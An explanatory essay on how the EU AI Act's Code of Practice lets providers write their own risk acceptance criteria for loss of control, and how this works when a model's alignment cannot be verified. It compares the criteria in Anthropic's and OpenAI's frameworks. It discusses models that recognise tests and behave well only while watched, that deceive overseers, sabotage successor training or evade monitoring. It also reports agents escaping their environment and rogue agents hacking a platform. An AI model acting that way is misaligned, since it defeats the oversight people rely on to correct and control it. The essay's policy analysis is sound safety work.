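# Risk acceptance criteria that AI providers set for themselves under the EU Code of Practice

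## What the EU asks of AI providers, and why "state of the art" may not be enough

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. A smaller part concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. These models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other businesses build them into their own products. A company that places such a model on the EU market is a "provider" under the Act. Every provider must produce some documents, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with what the Act calls systemic risk.

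In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how they can do so. A provider that signs it agrees to go ahead with a model only after determining that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria the provider writes itself. It is an open question whether such a determination can ever lead a provider to reject a model. The hardest case is a model whose alignment nobody can verify, meaning that nobody can establish whether it will behave as its developers intend after testing.

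### The models and the duties

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to downstream businesses and users.

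A model can come under these rules in two ways, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The people who drafted the relevant part of the code gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples in a July 2025 statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They explained that they had written that part of the code for some 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the arithmetic threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

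Article 55(1) gives the providers of these models four duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the text:

- to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including their sources;
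- to track serious incidents and report them;
- to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against attack.

The Article never uses the word "acceptable", and it sets no level of risk above which a provider must hold a model back. The phrase "state of the art" is part of the duty to evaluate, so it applies to the quality of the testing and not to the result. The Article also doesn't say how far a provider must mitigate a risk. The plain meaning of "mitigate" is to reduce, so a provider that cut a very large risk in half would have mitigated it.

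The EU's legislators drew such lines for AI systems elsewhere in the same law. The European Commission's *AI Act* explains that the law bans practices that pose an "unacceptable risk", including social scoring, so nobody has to work out whether a given social scoring system is acceptable. The legislators wrote no comparable list for the most advanced models.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An amending regulation postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not roll back anything that already applied, according to the information page *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later it sent its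 first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55(2) lets a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a formal European standard exists. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying.

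The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Thirteen independent experts led its drafting, according to the World Internet Conference (2025). Only the Safety and Security chapter (from here on "the Code") deals with systemic risk. The Commission appointed three chairs for this chapter, Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, and six vice-chairs. They worked on it for nine months, with several rounds of comments from providers, civil society and other experts, and said afterwards that the text had required "difficult trade-offs" within "challenging legal constraints".

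The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the full Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states in the objectives at the start of the chapter that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office could therefore in principle find that a provider had followed the Code and still fallen short of Article 55.

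In September 2026 the Commission's list of signatories had 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list slightly overstates how many companies follow that chapter, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* makes it optional for providers that neither have nor plan a systemic-risk model, and several of the smaller signatories may fall in that group. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. Before the first signatures became public, Meta had announced that it would not sign, as Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

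The Code also has some bearing on providers that have not signed it. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that the Code informs how the Commission assesses any alternative they offer.

Signatories must search for systemic risks of any kind, but there are four that they must assess for every model the Code covers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
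- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions;
- loss of control.

The Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible sources it lists include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, resistance to having goals changed, power-seeking, and models that create or improve other models. Alignment matters so much to this risk because the hazard is the model's own behaviour, whereas the usual worry with the other three risks is that a person will misuse the model.

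Loss of control could still seem speculative when the drafters put it on the list. By October 2026, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, was citing cases from that summer in which AI agents had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived people (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November she warned that incidents like the hack of the model-hosting platform Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents would probably recur. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents. It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

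### When the best methods are not good enough

Article 55 does not define "state of the art", but the Code defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever the providers of systemic-risk models accept among themselves, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate the risks. The state of the art is therefore something beyond the industry's own consensus.

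Both definitions rank a method against the other methods that exist, so a method can come first and still be poor. This is harmless in a mature field, where the leading methods have a long record of working. But the drafters did not consider this field mature. Recital (f) calls it "an evolving challenge" to determine which methods are most effective for making these models safe.

The Code nonetheless relies heavily on the phrase "state of the art". Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate a model, draw out its full abilities during the evaluation, model how harm could occur and estimate the risk. Recital (a) adds the general principle that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. The recital has no provision for cases in which even the most advanced method is inconclusive.

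Recital (g), on the precautionary principle, comes closer. It acknowledges that for some systemic risks the scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. But it says only that signatories should take trends in adoption and research into account when they *identify* risks. It does not mention holding a model back until the data improve.

Suppose a provider wants to know whether its new model, which can work on its own for days, is aligned. The provider runs the best existing alignment tests. It places the model in hundreds of staged situations where the model could lie to its overseers, disable a monitor or copy itself elsewhere, and it hires outside specialists to look for anything its own staff missed. The model behaves well throughout.

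There are at least two explanations for a model's good behaviour in tests. The model may be aligned, or it may recognise that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behave well for that reason. If the tests cannot distinguish between these explanations, the provider faces unverifiable alignment, meaning that no available method can establish that the model will behave as intended outside tests, even if it is perfectly safe.

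Passing the tests can be weak evidence that a model is aligned, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the provider initially puts the chance that the model is misaligned at 10 percent. An aligned model would pass the tests 99 times in 100, and a misaligned model that recognises tests would pass 95 times in 100. After a pass, the chance of misalignment is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.891), or about 9.6 percent, which is less than half a percentage point lower than before. If a misaligned model could not recognise the tests and passed only 5 times in 100, a pass would lower the chance to about 0.6 percent. A real provider also does not know which of these two pass rates applies to its own case.

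The Code anticipates this problem. Its definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and under-performing in it, and the Code requires state-of-the-art techniques that "minimise" the risk of such deception. But minimising a risk means reducing it as far as current techniques allow, so this standard is also comparative.

The provider in the example has met the state-of-the-art duty because it properly used the best tests available. But that duty does not determine whether a model with a 9.6 percent chance of misalignment is safe enough to release.

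If the Code contains a standard for what is safe enough, it has to be in Commitment 4, the acceptance step. The requirement to apply "appropriate" safety mitigations, for example, does not supply a separate standard. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, if need be by going beyond the state of the art. The purpose of the mitigations is to ensure that the systemic risks are acceptable, and the Code defines "acceptable" by reference to Commitment 4.

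### The acceptance step as a second test

Under Commitment 4, each signatory specifies acceptance criteria in its Framework, the standing document on how it manages systemic risk. It applies these criteria to each model, with a safety margin for error and change, and proceeds with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. The commitment rests on Article 55(1), which does not use the word "acceptable". The drafters evidently read "assess and mitigate" in that Article as including a duty to reach some sufficient level of safety.

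On paper, this is the second test that the example needs. The first covers the provider's methods and this one covers what those methods have left unresolved, so a provider could pass one and fail the other.

There are two views of whether that can happen in practice. On the first view, the step can block a model, because a provider may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. A provider that cannot tell whether its model is aligned has not made that finding, so it may not go ahead. The Code makes no exception for providers that tried their best. It also requires the safety margin to take account of the limitations of the assessment, so a provider cannot treat weak tests as if they were strong ones.

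On the second view, letting providers write their own criteria makes deployment acceptable by default. The same company builds the model, decides what risk is acceptable, and applies that decision to its own product, with money and competitive position at stake. The Code sets no maximum level of risk, so a provider might write that loss-of-control risk is acceptable whenever state-of-the-art testing has found no sign of misalignment. The second test would then repeat the first, and the model in the example would pass both.

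Several critics of the present arrangements lend this view some support, though none addresses exactly this point. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, an opinion piece that does not study particular Frameworks, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office has little control over the definitions it enforces against, because providers' own criteria still partly determine what counts as compliance and as safety. GovAI, writing about how providers evaluate and report biological risks, finds that the existing requirements leave them considerable discretion. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results. This would catch a provider that misreported its tests, but not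 one that reported them honestly and had set itself lenient criteria.

The wording of a criterion can therefore determine whether a model with inconclusive results is accepted. The model in the example would pass if the criterion were "acceptable if there is no evidence that the model is misaligned", but not if it were "acceptable if there is good evidence that the model is not misaligned". Commitment 4 does not specify which wording to use, but it requires the provider to justify its choice.

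## How a provider writes its acceptance criteria

Measure 4.1 of the Code sets the conditions that a provider's acceptance criteria must meet, and Measure 1.1(2) lists what the Framework must include alongside them. For loss of control, the provider must write the criteria as risk tiers, which are levels of systemic risk that it defines itself.

### The conditions for a risk tier

The Code of Practice requires a provider to define "appropriate" tiers in terms of model capabilities. The provider may also use propensities (a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways), risk estimates and other suitable metrics. Misalignment is a propensity and therefore optional, so a provider can satisfy this condition with loss-of-control tiers that don't mention alignment. For example, a tier might begin where a model can do a month of an engineer's work without help, regardless of how it would tend to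 use that ability.

Acceptance criteria can leave out alignment if the provider refuses to release any model above a certain level of capability, because the provider then only needs to measure that capability. The omission becomes a problem if the provider would release such a model with mitigations, because a misaligned model might get round them.

The Code also requires the tiers to be measurable but does not define the word. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by an organisation that evaluates advanced models, shows that this is much harder for some tiers than for others. A company can test whether a model has reached one of the template's loss-of-control tiers, which concerns AI research. The model must either complete, with 50 percent reliability, realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than double the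 speed of researchers' work. Another tier covers models that could sabotage safety-critical work inside an AI company, for instance by subverting its monitoring. METR gives no score for this tier and says only that such sabotage probably requires high reliability on long projects.

Because criteria must be measurable, a provider cannot use the most obvious criterion for loss of control, "the model is misaligned", if no available method can establish whether it is true. The criterion has to refer to something the provider can observe, such as the results of alignment tests or the share of misaligned models that those tests catch.

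Each set of tiers must include at least one that the model has not reached. This makes the provider plan a step ahead, but it does not limit how capable its models can become. If a provider has two tiers and its next model reaches the upper one, the provider can meet the requirement by writing a third, and it can do the same for every later model. METR also reads the requirement this way. In its notes on the biological and chemical tier, METR tells companies whose models have already reached that tier to add another.

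Tiers may not be suitable for some risks, such as those to fundamental rights, and the provider may then use other criteria instead. It must use tiers for the four risks that every signatory must assess, which include loss of control. It can add other criteria to its tiers, since Measure 4.1 requires tiers only as a minimum.

After defining the tiers, the provider must describe how it will use them to decide whether each risk and the model's overall systemic risk are acceptable. It must also justify how using them this way "ensures" that the risks are acceptable. METR points out that the Code prescribes no method for judging overall risk. One candidate METR lists is a numerical limit, such as at most a 10 percent chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Another is to multiply the likelihood of a harm by its impact.

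### What else the Framework must contain

Under Measure 1.1(2), the provider describes in general terms the safety and security mitigations it would need at each tier. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution and can draw on forecasts made with competitors, but the provider must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

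Finally, the provider states whether anyone outside the company, including governments, has a say in the decision to proceed and, if so, by what process. It does not have to give anyone a say. A note in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explained that the equivalent measure required providers only to disclose whether they had outside input. The final wording, "whether and, if so, by what process", has the same effect.

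CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk. But it argues that writing the criteria down in advance is an important safeguard, because it prevents providers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release (CSET, 2025).

The Code only partly supports setting tiers before seeing a model's results. A provider must finalise its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and no later than two weeks before placing it on the market. By the later of those dates, it may already have most of its test results. Measure 1.3 also allows the provider to update the Framework. It must record how and why it made each change, and give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of approving it. A provider that loosened a tier after seeing a model's results would therefore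 leave a record of the change, which may deter it, but no rule requires it to keep the old tier.

### The missing limit

The Code's glossary does not define "acceptable", and Measure 4.1 does not require a tier at which the provider refuses to release a model. Reaching a tier need only trigger more mitigation, so a Framework could require stronger mitigations at each tier without ever ruling out release.

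Whether such a Framework can block a model depends on what the provider lists as a mitigation. METR's template requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, before a company internally uses a model at the AI research tier. The safety case must show that the model will not sabotage the company, and both a governance board and an outside organisation must approve it. If nobody can make that argument convincingly, the company cannot go ahead. By contrast, a company can implement most of the measures at METR's sabotage tier without finding out whether the model is aligned. These include monitoring the model's reasoning, restricting its permissions and having humans approve high-stakes decisions.

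All three drafts of the Code required a tier for risk that was too high, at least without mitigations.

| Version | Tier the provider had to define | Outside reference point for the tiers |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One at which the risk is intolerable without appropriate safeguards | None, though the choice of mitigations should build on AI Office guidance |
| Second draft, December 2024 | One at which the risk is unacceptable, for every identified risk | Best practice, international approaches and AI Office guidance; where possible, a scale comparable across providers |
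| Third draft, March 2025 | One at which the risk is unacceptable, for the four listed risks | Best practices that recognised international bodies or expert groups endorse, or AI Office guidance |
| Final Code, July 2025 | One that the model has not reached | None in Measure 4.1 |

The European Commission's first draft also required providers to state the conditions under which they would not proceed with a model, or would withdraw or delete an existing one. They had to specify when a decision would need outside authorisation, for example from the AI Office. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) set a target for 100 percent of identified risks to have an unacceptable tier, with an explanation of how the provider chose it.

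Measure II.1.2 of the third draft is the closest predecessor of the current Measure 4.1. It required at least one "unacceptable systemic risk tier" for each of the four listed risks. Providers also had to describe the conditions and procedures under which insufficient mitigations would keep them from proceeding, and the steps they would take to stop. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the draft, Hugging Face welcomed the measure for making release decisions more transparent.

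The drafters illustrated the measure with two partial examples but made clear that they did not endorse the content. One was a cyber tier for models that can fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation. This tier required a level of security that, according to the example, did not yet exist. The other was a loss-of-control tier for a model that "sabotages the development and use of future models" by poisoning their training data and inserting backdoors. The drafters headed this example "Systemic risk tier should not be reached" and made no exception for models with mitigations.

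A provider would have to rewrite that loss-of-control tier before using it in a Framework today. The tier describes something a model does, whereas the final Code requires tiers that start from what a model can do. The rewritten tier would cover all models capable of such sabotage, including those that would never attempt it.

Removing the unacceptable tier probably mattered less than the tier's name suggests. The third draft called the tier unacceptable "particularly in the absence of" appropriate mitigations, so a provider could often have added mitigations and released a model that reached it. Providers would also have chosen the tier's level themselves. Removing the written conditions for stopping and the requirement to align the criteria with practices that outside bodies endorse mattered more.

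The final text is stricter in other respects. The third draft asked providers to compare risks with their criteria to "inform" their decision on whether to proceed, whereas they may now proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. The third draft also required them to justify how they chose their tiers and to link each tier to a harmful outcome. The final Code requires them to justify the claim that using the tiers ensures acceptable risk, which is harder to do.

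The final Code does not explain these changes. According to the revision notes published with the third draft, the drafters had dropped the comparable scale because it contradicted providers' flexibility to define tiers in different ways. The European Commission's announcement of that draft, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), likewise reports that the chairs stressed balancing clear commitments with flexibility as the technology evolves. The drafters may have removed the unacceptable tier for the same reason, but that is a guess.

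The final Code does not require providers to name an unacceptable level of risk, but some accounts of it still use the vocabulary of the drafts, which could easily suggest otherwise. METR's template, which replaced a version based on the third draft, mentions an "unacceptable systemic risk tier" in several places, although its notes state that the Code does not prescribe the tiers. The Future of Life Institute describes a duty to take corrective action when risks are "deemed unacceptable", and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) paraphrases the Code in a similar way.

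The paraphrase also loses a distinction that matters when a provider cannot verify a model's alignment. The Code requires action when risks are "not determined to be acceptable", which includes cases where the provider cannot tell whether they are acceptable.

### Whether "appropriate" is circular

The Code sets no limit, so what a tier contains depends heavily on the word "appropriate". An appropriate tier must be suitable and necessary for its purpose, but the glossary adds that a provider may achieve this "through best practices", meaning the practices that providers accept among themselves.

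A critic could argue that this is circular. If a tier is appropriate whenever it follows best practice, and providers decide what best practice is, then a lenient tier becomes appropriate once enough providers adopt it. The few companies involved compete, but they all benefit from being able to release their models. The third draft was less open to this objection because it required alignment with practices that outside bodies endorsed.

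Under the glossary's definition, best practice is one *means* of achieving a purpose, and the tier still has to be suitable and necessary for that purpose. A tier that all providers use but that does not help to control the risk fails the definition. Recital (i) supports this reading, since it requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. It describes this kind of interpretation as "particularly important" given the pace of AI development. The Framework as a whole must also be state-of-the-art, which by definition goes beyond best practice, so a provider cannot meet that requirement just by matching the rest of the industry.

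The definition of best practice covers only processes, measures, methodologies, methods and techniques. Providers might agree on the best way to test for misalignment, but that would not determine how high a chance of misalignment is acceptable.

Agreement among providers therefore cannot make a tier appropriate by itself. A smaller circularity remains, however, because the tiers are meant to determine whether risk is acceptable, and under the Code the provider's tiers also define what "acceptable" means.

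Providers must justify how their criteria ensure acceptable risk, so "acceptable" must have some meaning independent of those criteria. Otherwise, any criteria would ensure acceptable risk, and the provider would have nothing to justify. The Code's stated objectives suggest what the word might mean, since they include "a high level of protection of health, safety, and fundamental rights" as well as support for innovation. Recital (i) also requires signatories to read the Code in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act, so the AI Office could make the meaning more precise. Neither the objectives nor the recital contains a number, but criteria that allowed a substantial chance of catastrophe would be hard to reconcile with a high level of protection.

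### Two criteria for the same model

Two invented sets of criteria show how much the Code leaves for providers to decide. Both use the same three tiers, based on how long an expert would need for the tasks that a model completes with 50 percent reliability.

| Risk tier | Lenient criteria | Strict criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: up to 8 hours | Acceptable with routine monitoring | Acceptable with routine monitoring |
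| Tier 2: more than 8 and up to 200 hours | Acceptable with closer monitoring if the best available tests find no sign of misalignment | Acceptable with closer monitoring if the model passes tests that catch at least 9 in 10 misaligned models, including models that recognise tests |
| Tier 3: more than 200 hours | Same as tier 2, with constant monitoring | Not acceptable |

The model in the earlier example can work on its own for days and behaves well in every alignment test. If it can complete tasks of up to 60 hours, it falls in tier 2. Both sets of criteria meet the formal conditions, because the tiers are defined by capabilities the provider can measure, the model has not reached tier 3, and each tier comes with mitigations.

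The lenient criteria let the provider accept the model because the tests found nothing, but the strict criteria require it to find out first how good the tests are. It can estimate this by deliberately training misaligned models and counting how many the tests catch, although these are an imperfect substitute for a model that became misaligned by accident. Researchers call them "model organisms", and the Code lists them among its examples of evaluation methods. If the provider trains 20 model organisms that can recognise tests, and the tests catch only one, the strict criteria require it to refuse the new model.

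The lenient criteria would stop a model that lied to its overseers during testing, but not one that behaved well in tests that probably would not have exposed a misaligned model. The strict criteria would stop both, but they would also block a perfectly aligned model if the tests were poor. A provider might reasonably object that this makes its release depend on the progress of a whole research field.

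### Whether the duty to justify excludes the lenient criteria

The provider with the lenient criteria still has to justify how those criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable. In the earlier example, a pass lowered the chance of misalignment only from 10 percent to about 9.6 percent, because misaligned models that recognise tests would nearly always pass. If the tests met the strict standard of catching 9 in 10 misaligned models, a pass would lower it to about 1.1 percent. On a plain reading of "ensure", the lenient criteria seem to fail, because they admit 95 of every 100 misaligned models.

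The provider could respond that misalignment was unlikely to begin with. If the initial chance was 1 in 1,000, the chance after the model passes the tests is about 0.96 in 1,000, which might be acceptable. But the tests barely lower the chance, so the provider would be relying on its initial estimate and would need to defend it with other evidence, such as how it trained the model.

Alternatively, the provider could argue that its monitoring would catch a misaligned model before the model did serious harm. This argument is more promising because it doesn't require the provider to verify alignment. But the provider would have to show that the monitoring works against a model trying to evade it, which the lenient criteria don't require. Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin for the possibility that a model circumvents or subverts its mitigations.

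Under recital (c), the assessment and mitigation of risks should be proportionate to those risks, which could justify less scrutiny for a model that poses little risk. Appealing to this recital instead would not help the provider here, because it doesn't know whether its model poses little risk.

The duty to justify therefore rules out adopting the lenient criteria without further reasons, at least where the provider knows that its tests are weak. To keep them, it would have to write down its real reasons for confidence, which others could then challenge. But Measure 4.1 sets no standard for how strong a justification must be, and a Framework needs approval only under the provider's own governance procedures before it takes effect. A provider could adopt the lenient criteria with a poor justification and release a model under them. This would arguably breach the Code, but the AI Office would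 have to notice the poor justification and act on it.

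## What providers have written about loss of control

Some AI companies wrote rules for dangerous models well before the Code required any. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by the end of 2025, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

These policies are voluntary and may differ from the Frameworks that signatories give to the AI Office. OpenAI wrote a separate document for regulatory purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which follows the structure of the Code, with a section on the acceptance determination and risk tiers for all four listed risks, including loss of control. OpenAI describes it as applying parts of its existing approach to specific legal obligations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) likewise leaves any legal requirements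 that go beyond it to separate documents. The voluntary policies still matter because companies use them to explain how they decide which risks to take.

### Thresholds for misalignment and automated research

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, two of which concern loss of control. One, for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately able to pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. Such systems cross the threshold if they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. In the near term, Anthropic expects this to apply mostly inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence staff use to judge its safety.

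Despite its name, the threshold doesn't require any sign of misalignment, so even a perfectly aligned model crosses it if it has enough access and skill.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. At the misalignment threshold, it recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. The argument can draw on restrictions on what the models can access, tests showing that they could not commit sabotage unnoticed, monitoring, and evidence that they do not tend to deceive. A developer with only the test results from the earlier example could not make this argument, because nearly every misaligned model would pass those tests.

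Anthropic's plan for itself is more modest. The company will report on its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It expects to meet its own recommendation but gives no guarantee, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Under the strict criteria in the previous section, this difficulty in verifying alignment would have been a reason to refuse the model.

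Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument in eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour generally. A limitation the report lists is that models may recognise that they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether such an assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. No test score determines whether the argument is strong enough. Each report must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, so Anthropic could accept a sizeable risk if it thought the benefits were large enough.

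Anthropic's other relevant threshold concerns the automation of AI research. It is reached if Anthropic's models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. In the policy's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so the effective scale of AI development grows ninefold. A year at double speed would bring two such steps, or 81-fold growth.

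At this point Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including from the models themselves. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments and published reports with outside review. It again recommends more to the industry than it plans to do itself, saying that developers should argue convincingly that their models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. It says developers should also examine whether the models have manipulated the evidence, because AI systems may by then do much of the research behind the risk assessment. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

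OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company rewrote in April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI warns that self-improvement could create new challenges for human control of AI systems. It promises not to deploy models above its thresholds until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks of severe harm, but OpenAI itself decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

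OpenAI's top level for self-improvement, called Critical, begins at "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or at a fivefold speed-up in producing a new generation of models. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the fivefold threshold is too permissive, since Anthropic's is twofold, and that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how to compare one release with another. It adds that, in the documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no external evaluator had tested.

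The comparison between twofold and fivefold is rough because the two companies measure progress differently. The complaint about measurement is harder to answer, and it also applies to Anthropic, which concedes that its own threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The essay proposes a simpler rule, under which OpenAI would halt once its models could complete, with 50 percent reliability, tasks that take an expert two months. An independent body would make that judgement. This limit would be easier to check and would not require verifying alignment, but it would also stop aligned models.

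In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a stricter approach to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to put the practice into rules.

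Google DeepMind uses thresholds called critical capability levels and applies some mitigations before a model reaches them. Google DeepMind (2025) updated the company's framework in September 2025, two months after the Code came out. The update added a fuller account of its risk assessment, including "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which Commitment 4 of the Code requires. In April 2026 the company added another kind of threshold, tracked capability levels, in certain domains.

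The table sets out the thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI that bear most directly on loss of control.

| Threshold | What the company looks for | What follows | Is "do not release" an outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Systems with the access and skill for sabotage that could lead to catastrophe | Reports on capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk | Not automatically; executives weigh risks against benefits |
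| Anthropic: automated AI research | Models that could replace all its researchers, or a doubling of AI progress that automation plausibly explains | Logging, security research, alignment assessments and published reports | Only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, Critical level | A superhuman AI researcher, or new generations of models five times as fast | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Yes, until OpenAI considers the safeguards sufficient |

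Each of these thresholds depends on what models can do, how a company uses them or how fast research moves. Providers consider alignment later, when they argue that their safeguards are good enough. Anthropic recognises that relying on such arguments is a weakness, because developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. It concludes that third parties should probably decide which arguments are adequate.

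### Thresholds without a level of acceptable risk

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the twelve frameworks that existed in 2025. They scored each one on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each score. SaferAI had already rated AI companies' risk management before this assessment.

The overall scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent.

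One group of criteria concerned risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on this group. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, numerical or otherwise. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a stated tolerance, a company defines acceptable risk implicitly through the mitigations it happens to choose, and outsiders have little to examine. They add that a stated tolerance makes it visible when a company lowers its standards.

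In their scheme, a company applies its risk tolerance through pairs of measurements, one of the danger and one of how well the mitigations work. If the danger passes a certain point, the mitigations must reach a corresponding level, and if they can't, the company pauses. The strict criteria in the previous section had this form at tier 2. Anthropic and OpenAI set thresholds that serve as a version of the first measurement. For the second, they use phrases such as "strong argument" and "sufficiently minimize".

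Stelling and colleagues also found that mitigations for loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped". The scheme called for measures that companies could commit to, but companies typically described open research questions. A company cannot specify how well a mitigation must work if it does not yet know what the mitigation will be.

The results also affect what "best practice" can mean under the Code. The best practice among the twelve companies would score 75 percent for governance, but only 39 percent for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting a tolerance. Companies therefore have little to learn from one another about how much risk to accept, and a provider could match the best of its peers and still have no clear limit.

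The scoring involves judgement, and its benchmark comes from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the assessment. The criteria cover whether a commitment exists, but not its quality or whether the company keeps it. Anthropic's score of 34 percent predates the February 2026 rewrite of its framework. The finding on risk tolerance depends less on the scoring than the rankings do, because any reader can check whether a framework states how much risk is too much.

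*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies' practices with established standards and finds that the two are often misaligned. It lists open problems both in setting risk criteria and in deciding whether to accept a risk. It relies most on a safety standard that defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. In the standard sequence, an organisation sets its criteria during planning, before it analyses any risk.

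By that definition, a capability threshold measures only part of the risk. It gives some indication of severity, because a more capable model could do more damage. The probability of loss of control depends above all on whether the model is aligned and, if it isn't, whether the safeguards would contain it. A capability threshold is therefore most useful for models well below it, which may be too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever their goals. For models above the threshold, a company still has to decide what probability it will accept.

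### Measuring risk against competitors

Stelling and colleagues report that several companies also use criteria that measure risk relative to competitors. They warn that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

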